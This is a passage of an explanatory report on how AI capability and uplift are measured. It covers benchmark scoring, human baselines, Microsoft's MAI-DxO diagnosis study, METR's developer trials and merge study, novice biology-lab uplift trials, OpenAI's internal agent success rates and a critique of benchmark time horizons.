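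The scoring rule also has a large effect. Suppose a client needs all ten parts of a project, and a model has an independent 65% chance of getting each part right. Its average rubric score would be 65%, but the client could accept only about 1.3% of its projects (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). The acceptance rate rises to about 16% if the chance per part is 83%, and to about 60% if it is 95%.

Acceptance can therefore stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly. In this simple model, the RLI's rise from 2.5% to 16.1% corresponds to an improvement from about 69% to 83% on each part. Real mistakes aren't independent, since one wrong rent can make seven items wrong at once. For the same average score, clustered mistakes leave more projects with no mistakes, so the acceptance rate is higher than the formula gives.

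In graphic design, AI work can do well in a vote and still be unacceptable to someone who needs to use it. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) collects blind votes on designs for real client briefs from the freelance marketplace Contra. Human designers' work is rated 1739 and Claude Fable 5.2's is rated 1713, so voters should prefer the human design only about 54% of the time. An unreleased system called Gestalt is well above both, at 1931. Yet about a month earlier, Epoch had turned down the crowded chart from Fable 5.1, the previous version. Voters only choose the better-looking of two designs, whereas Epoch also needed a chart that made a particular point in its own style.

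None of these suites can show that AI could take over a whole occupation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a similar benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Many jobs require someone to work out what the task is first.

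### What makes a human baseline credible

A claim that an AI is "better than professionals" means little unless readers know which professionals it was compared with and how they worked. The comparison should be with the people who would otherwise do the job. Stewart relays an example from Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI, who tested models on the video game Slay the Spire. At the hardest difficulty, the best AI model wins 20% of its games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The AI would look much better next to a random sample of players, which would be the right comparison for ranking it among everyone who plays but not for a claim about expert skill.

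Testers can sensibly choose either of two policies on time and tools. They can give people exactly what the AI gets, which makes the test a fair comparison of ability. Or they can let people work as they normally do, with reference books, software and colleagues, which shows what an employer would gain or lose by switching to AI. Readers will misinterpret a study of the first kind if they assume people worked under their normal conditions.

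Incentives affect how well people perform, and they are easy to overlook. People paid a flat fee per answer have a reason to hurry, and a clinician volunteering at the end of a long shift may give up on a test case that they would pursue for a real patient. Paying a bonus for correct answers helps. METR asked its experts to finish as fast as they could, which works for measuring how long tasks take but would be a poor way to measure how accurate people can be.

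The precision of a human average depends on the number of people tested as well as the number of answers they give. Suppose true accuracy varies among doctors with a standard deviation of 12 points. An average over five doctors then has a standard error of at least 12/√5, or 5.4 points, even if each doctor completes a thousand cases. With 21 doctors, this minimum falls to 2.6 points. A report should therefore give the number of people and the spread of their scores as well as the average. It should also include those who gave up.

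### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question the patient, order tests and argue over possible diagnoses. Microsoft AI announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). A similar announcement from June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), put the system's accuracy at more than four times that of experienced physicians.

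Most of the figures come from 304 very hard cases that had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Between them, the two announcements contain four comparisons:

| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases in 2025, doctors without references | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| NEJM cases in 2026, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| NEJM cases in 2026, doctors with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
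| Typical emergency cases in 2026 | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

MAI-DxO's accuracy hardly changes, so the gap changes mostly because the doctors' scores do. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* explains that the 21 American and British generalists in the 2025 test had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Few doctors would tackle a baffling case that way. In the 2026 figures, which 박 (2026) gives in full in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reference materials alone raised doctors' accuracy from 22% to 36%.

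Choosing typical cases narrows the gap further. These cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset of visits to an American emergency department, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). If one patient in a hundred were as hard to diagnose as the NEJM cases and the rest were like these, the overall gap would be 33 points, almost the same as for typical cases alone. Yet *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) leads with the hard cases. It correctly reports that MAI-DxO was "more than twice as accurate" on them, but most doctors rarely see such patients.

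The doctors in the comparison were also generalists. In a hospital, specialists or a team from several departments would normally take over cases like those in the NEJM, and Microsoft didn't test either. So the 47-point gap doesn't show that MAI-DxO is better than the care such patients would get in a large hospital. The gap is more relevant to a remote clinic, where the alternative may be one generalist with a search engine.

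Even with these limits, a 33-point lead on typical cases is too large to attribute to a few missing reference books, given that references added 14 points on the harder cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and didn't establish patient outcomes. The study also didn't measure how well doctors do when they work with the system.

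An April 2026 study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston came closer to ordinary practice by including actual emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors. The hospital had already treated those patients, so the model's answers couldn't affect their care. Microsoft is now working with the same hospital on a study of MAI-DxO with real patients.

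## Measuring what people achieve with AI help

In Microsoft's diagnosis study, the doctors and the AI worked separately. But most people use AI as a helper, so uplift, the difference AI makes to what they achieve, is also worth measuring. Researchers measure it with an experiment much like a drug trial.

### How an uplift trial works

Suppose a firm wants to know whether Larch makes its programmers faster. Comparing the jobs they did with Larch to the jobs they did without it could mislead, because programmers tend to choose Larch for the jobs that suit it. If those are also the simpler jobs, they would have been quick anyway. The firm can avoid this problem by running a trial in which a coin flip decides, for each job, whether the programmer may use Larch. The two sets of jobs are then alike on average in everything except access to Larch, so a difference too large to be luck must come from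 that access.

The firm can randomise jobs or people. If it randomises jobs, every programmer does some with AI and some without, so differences between fast and slow programmers largely cancel out and even a small trial can be fairly precise. Randomising people gives everyone time to settle into one way of working, but the trial needs many more participants because people differ so much.

The result also depends on what the people without Larch have instead. They might have no AI, ordinary web search, or last year's model, and each comparison gives a different uplift. The firm has to choose an outcome to measure too, such as hours per job, jobs per month or sales.

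When the outcome is time, researchers usually compare logarithms, because a few very long jobs would otherwise dominate the averages. Let d be the average of ln(time) with AI minus the average of ln(time) without it. The ratio of typical times is then e^d, and the standard error of d is

SE = s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of jobs with and without AI, and s is the standard deviation of the log times.

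Say the firm runs 50 jobs each way, and a typical job takes 40 minutes with Larch and 60 without. Then d is ln(40/60), or −0.41. If s is 0.9, the standard error is 0.18 and the 95% interval for d runs from −0.76 to −0.05. This means people work between 1.05 and 2.1 times as fast with Larch, with a best estimate of 1.5, so after 100 paid jobs the firm can't tell a trivial gain from a doubling. With 200 jobs each way, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 1.8.

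("50% faster" and "33% less time" both describe this result, so it's worth checking which kind of percentage a headline uses.)

### METR's developer trials

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025 and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

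The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, because the models are well over a year old and the participants knew their code unusually well. Their mistaken belief that they had worked faster matters more today. Skilled professionals got the direction wrong when estimating their own working time, so anyone who relies on a staff survey to measure speed should expect large errors.

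In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported the raw results the following February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
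| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both new intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish a speed-up. Some online posts still presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost, a claim Bowley (2026) corrected in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

METR worried more about which developers and tasks were missing from the study than about the width of the intervals. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with working without AI.

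Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large speedup. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that take an hour each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 48 hours by hand and 12 with AI, so AI makes the developer four times as fast. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial finds no effect. Randomly assigning the submitted tasks to be done with or without AI makes the two groups comparable, but the trial still can't measure AI's effect on tasks that were never submitted.

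Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked. If three agents finish three tasks during the same hour and the developer records an hour for each, the data show three hours of work. Others did better or worse work depending on whether they had AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in the no-AI group.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds and a poor guide to the true effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that recent models cause "material acceleration", but it also calls the trial method "now unreliable". Both can be true because the selection problems mostly hide gains, which makes a real speed-up likely but leaves its size almost completely uncertain. The heaviest users of AI are missing from the data, and they matter most for judging how much AI is accelerating AI research.

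### One task, two models

By November 2026, METR had tried a different design. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further). Each participant had eight hours of active human time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

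People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group had after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids the main problems of the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have no reason to stay away, and participants can't hold back the tasks that AI does best. But METR learns about only one task. Making a script faster gives quick and exact feedback, which suits current models. The same two models might differ much less on planning a research project.

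The 1.8 also compares people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were 1.5 times as fast on this task as people with no AI, people with Fable 5 would be 2.7 times as fast as people with no AI. The 1.5 is hypothetical, and finding the real figure would require a group that had no AI.

A speed-up measured this way also depends on how the work progresses. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group made nearly all its gains in the first five hours and then got stuck. A group using a slightly better model could match that final result in a little over four hours. The measured time saving would be large, although the two groups' finished scripts would run at almost the same speed. Readers therefore need the final results as well as the time ratio. Since this was a pilot on a single task, its method is its most useful result,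 and the 1.8 is a rough first measurement.

### Feeling faster, doing more and producing value

A programmer who works three times as fast doesn't necessarily produce three times as much value. METR (2026) therefore surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately, defining speed as the difference in how long tasks take and value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". METR received 349 responses between February and April 2026. The median answer for speed was a 3x gain, while median answers for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

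People can honestly report a larger gain in speed than in value. Someone may use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of three, and count that as triple speed. But if the dashboard was not worth three hours of work, the gain from using AI is worth less than two hours. The survey relies on people's own judgement, which was badly wrong in METR's first trial, so both the speed and value figures could be too high.

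Companies will probably keep using surveys anyway, because they are easy to run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests staff surveys as one of the easiest ways for AI companies to track the automation of their own research, and says that randomised trials take significantly more effort.

Activity records don't depend on people's memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

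The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. But other things besides AI also changed at the company during that year, and nobody had randomised AI use.

He and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each developer with their own past, and then with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, which is 1.5 times as many. If those colleagues meanwhile go from 20 to 24, or 1.2 times as many, the estimated effect of AI is to multiply pull requests by 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same proportion without AI, which nobody can check directly.

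Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been without AI, at the level of use in April 2026. This is well short of the raw doubling. A small part of the gain came when developers first adopted AI, and most came with accumulated use. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with developers who haven't adopted AI yet, put the average gain after adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. That is reasonable, but it leaves estimates of the gain due to AI ranging from roughly 15% to 50%.

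Simply comparing users with non-users would have greatly overstated AI's effect, because early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive before they had AI. Other firms may well gain less, since this company paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged experiments.

A public target also gives people a reason to game it, but the developers did produce more code. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas the easiest trick, splitting each change into several small ones, would have made it shrink. Fixes and new features grew faster than the total, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

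Much of the strain fell on code review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The company later reverted about the same share of changes as before, which is reassuring, but a serious design mistake can take more than a few months to surface. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. These records don't measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

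Software releases are a closer measure of what people achieve with AI help than coding activity is. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time behind a release, and deciding, testing and coordinating take the other 64%. If AI makes only the coding faster, by a factor of 2.8, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, and the team can release about 30% more. The same figures could also appear without a bottleneck, if developers used AI to write a lot of code they never meant to release. In either case, the figures show that a large rise in activity can go with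 a modest rise in finished products.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate uplift from activity. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers from coding agents alone. In a simplified version, if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the output, while a square root gives 2.8 times. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed relationship between code and research output, which is much harder to measure than lines of code.

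Anthropic found a similar gap between activity and results in its own trial in another field. In March 2026 it randomly gave 400 social scientists access to its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more papers may still come. The trial also measured the effect of free access, which changed people's habits only moderately. In the group with access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect could have been bigger if everyone with access had used the agent and nobody in the control group had used AI.

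The same study followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. This might be because productive researchers adopt new tools early, as productive developers did at He's software company, rather than because agents increase the output of papers. The randomised part of the study is better evidence, and so far it shows an increase in work started.

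### When the model knows and the user doesn't

A model can also give people no measurable uplift even when it is very good at the task on its own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group could use any source they liked.

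The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time.

To benefit from a model, a user has to give it the important facts, receive good advice and then recognise it. Suppose people describe the problem well enough in 60% of conversations, the model gets 95% of those right, and people pick out the correct suggestion 60% of the time. Then 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 gives 34%, even though the model hardly ever makes a mistake. (The two 60% figures are invented, but they show that a nearly perfect middle step can't rescue weak ones on either side.)

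All three models were old by late 2026. A newer model may ask better follow-up questions and state its main conclusion more clearly, which could raise its users' scores a lot while barely changing its own score. The study is therefore poor evidence about how much today's chatbots help patients, but good evidence that developers should test medical products with the people who will use them, even when the model scores 95% by itself.

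### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that models could help inexperienced people acquire dangerous biological skills, and some companies use evidence of uplift when they set safety thresholds. Models do well on written biology tests, but answering questions correctly is different from carrying out laboratory work.

Some studies have novices attempt the tests themselves. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a scientific background for written questions and 47 with scientific training and programming experience for computing tasks. Such studies are comparatively quick and can measure whether people get better answers with AI, but not whether they could use those answers in a lab.

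In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants worked on five tasks in a real laboratory, without human guidance, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The AI group had models without the usual safety filters, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

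The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it is without AI, having no effect, or multiplying it by about 2.6.

So few participants succeeded that the main result provides very little information. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, but the work was much harder than they expected. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

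Doubling the odds from a base of 6.6% gives a success rate of about 12%, so nine or ten of the 77 people would succeed on average, instead of five. Chance alone often produces a difference of four or five people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds with an ordinary two-sided test, the study would have needed about 800 participants, each in a laboratory for eight weeks.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more out of their data. For a typical task, the estimated success rate was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even those they didn't finish. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. The upper end of the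 interval is more useful for policy, because it makes a tenfold gain on typical tasks from those models look very unlikely.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group became less confident over the eight weeks that the models were helping. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people pick up by watching and doing and that text conveys badly. If that were the whole explanation, better models might not help much.

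*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offered evidence for another explanation. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, the three researchers read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with laboratory notebooks. They focused on one planning step that people could do entirely on a computer, where a model should be most useful.

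The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting past this step, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt, and the 12 successes are 41% of those 29. So some failures that looked like poor practical skill may have begun with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% a possible upper figure, since the people who chose the right plan may also have been better at the practical work.

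They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, but it might not, because a novice still has to get the correct advice from the model and be able to carry it out. In the medical study, people lost most of the benefit at that stage.

The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 accounts for chance and for differences between people and tasks, but it applies only to the models available in the summer of 2025. A better model released a year later could produce a value above 2.62.

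## How well benchmark results predict success in real work

Testing whether a benchmark predicts success in real work requires comparing its results with an outcome that was not used to build it. The comparison should use the same model for both, on tasks of similar kind and length.

Larch, the invented model, has a 50% time horizon of four hours. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula predicts that it will complete 65% of tasks that take people two hours. Suppose a firm gives Larch 200 two-hour tasks from its own backlog and Larch completes 70, or 35%. The formula would predict that rate for a model with a one-hour horizon, so Larch's effective horizon on this firm's work is a quarter of its benchmark horizon.

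The benchmark could still be useful for choosing a model. If the firm tries ten models and they rank in roughly the same order as on the benchmark, the benchmark predicts their order well, even if every model does much worse than its score suggests.

A gap like Larch's can have several causes, and the firm can test for each by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Missing context | Give the model the project's documents and past discussions |
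| Unclear goals | Have the person who wants the work write a full specification, or answer the model's questions |
| Quality that automated tests don't cover | Have reviewers judge the same work that the tests judged |
| Choice of tasks to delegate | Draw tasks at random from the whole workload, and give the same set to each new model |

The effects of context and clear goals can depend on each other, so the firm should also test both changes together. Documents alone might raise Larch's success rate from 35% to 40%, and a specification alone might raise it to 45%. Both together might raise it to 65%, because Larch needs the specification to identify the relevant documents.

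### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

METR isolated the question of quality in a study published in March 2026. It asked four software maintainers whether they would merge code that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark scored by automated tests. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

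Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of those. To correct for this, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 out of 100 tasks and the maintainers accept 20 of its changes, its corrected acceptance rate is 20%/0.68, or 29%.

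Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The corrected acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

The 68% comes from only 47 fixes, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. In the example, the corrected rate would be 36% if the true figure were 55%, and 25% if it were 81%. Both rates are far below the benchmark score of 60%.

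Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, developers write tests to check one change, not to define what every good solution must do. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks where this happens could be as high as 19%, so METR's acceptance rates may be slightly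 too low.

The AI models had a harder job than the human developers in one respect, because they had one attempt, while developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment on it. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But METR also made the models' job easier by telling maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though a real project might require them.

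All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rejection rate of one half may not apply to current models. But the study clearly shows that quality alone can create a large gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers, because both measures were applied to the same code for the same task.

METR's evidence about progress is much weaker. Benchmark scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. On scikit-learn, acceptance seemed to improve faster than the benchmark score, though that could easily be chance.

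### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has studied work that its own researchers hand to coding agents. These tasks come from people who need the results, so they are closer to real use than a fixed test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", measures how unevenly the agents perform. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

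| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, described an earlier version of the method. That version used an AI agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded, grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

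Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make a success rate look more precise than it is. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. A classifier can also mistake a confident final message for a finished job. OpenAI could check for this by having researchers judge a random sample of tasks.

Agents can be useful even when their rate of success without help is low. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, the 35% of tasks completed without help would be less than half of all successes, and agents would have completed over 70% of these tasks in total, with or without help. OpenAI's statement in September that it had built an "automated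 research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, should also be read as allowing for human help, because OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. But researchers interviewed for the same study complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

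The rise from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret because researchers chose different tasks in October than in March. If they had learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, success would have risen even if the models hadn't improved. With success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, the overall rate is 52% when the two kinds of task are equally common and 68% when there are four monitoring tasks for every serving task.

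According to the September report, researchers' use of agents for monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August, which would tend to raise the average success rate. They also delegated more high-level and longer work, which would tend to lower it. Comparing tasks of the same estimated length partly corrects for this change in the mix of tasks, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. For example, watching a training run for three hours takes more patience than skill.

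### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that internal records like OpenAI's expose a serious error in forecasts of AI progress. He converts a model's score on Epoch's capability index into the time horizon METR would be expected to measure, then compares that with the horizon agents achieve on a company's own work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which Naam bases on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

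Naam estimates that the leading models on 1 September had an 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon is therefore about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer comparisons, because for those he matched the benchmark estimates to the models in the companies' data.

Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work and to the tendency to build benchmarks from tasks that a program can mark. He also argues that the gap is growing, so people should stop relying on forecasts that extend benchmark trends, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The scenario's original version implies horizons more than 110 times as long as the internal ones.

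The size of the gap is easier to judge at a fixed task length. If Naam used the same 12-minute figure for his ratio of 33, the benchmark horizon for OpenAI's models is about 6.6 hours at 80% success. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula then predicts 89% success on two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents achieved 46%.

An error in converting the index could explain some of this, and Naam lists the objection that Epoch's index might not be the ideal measure. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, and when Epoch launched the index, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to about five points on the index. The error would therefore have to be about 25 points to explain the whole factor, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The ratios of 133 and 177 are less reliable because they rely on a horizon of 26.7 hours, and METR considered even 50% horizons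 above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks.

METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR's times mostly come from people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may be for a researcher who knows it well. If newcomers would need four times as long as OpenAI estimates, a three-hour task in OpenAI's data would be a 12-hour task on METR's scale, and the predicted success rate would fall from 89% to 72%.

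Impossible tasks greatly shorten 80% horizons. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't access, or to make a wrong idea work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but companies can't. Suppose 19 out of every 100 requests are impossible. To succeed on 80 of the 100, an agent must complete 80 of the other 81. With a slope of 0.6, it can do that only on tasks about 1/32 as long as those on which it completes 80% of possible requests.

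So impossible tasks could produce almost all of Naam's factor of 33, even if the agents did every possible task as well as the benchmark predicts. Naam also lists this objection. But impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap at two to four hours. If 19% of the requests there were impossible, predicted success would fall only from 89% to 72%. Nearly half would have to be impossible for it to fall to 46%.

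If newcomers need four times as long and 19% of the requests are impossible, predicted success falls to 58%. Unclear goals and stricter standards could plausibly account for the remaining 12 points. In METR's merge study, stricter standards alone made a larger difference, although the models were older. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI would have to have people attempt some of the failed tasks to learn how many were impossible.

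Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so the same comparison isn't possible. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate is a share of the company's work, weighted by human working time and partly rated by Claude itself, so it can't be converted into a success rate on delegated tasks.

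METR has always been open about the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. Its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), starts from the problem that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". The full title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and working on it. His criticism applies most to people who treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can delegate.

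He is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how reliably agents complete the work researchers give them. But dividing every benchmark horizon by 33 wouldn't give a reliable horizon for real work, because the 33 depends on the 80% threshold and would change a lot with a few more or fewer impossible requests.

### Is real work improving as fast?

If agents' time horizons on real work were always a thirty-third of their benchmark horizons, both would double in the same time. Whether the gap is widening, as Naam claims, therefore matters more for forecasts than how large it is now.

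OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check. Agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. At a 23% success rate, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months.

To estimate horizons, one can place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through them:

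| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months on this estimate, slightly slower than the benchmark trend of roughly four months. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam found the same slow growth at 80% between June and October, and his internal horizon of 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes estimated here.

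The 80% row is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data. The slow growth has at least two possible explanations. Agents may still make careless mistakes on short tasks, in which case companies will have to keep checking their work for a long time. Or a fixed share of requests may be impossible. If that share is a fifth, no agent can succeed more than 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon will stay short however capable agents become.

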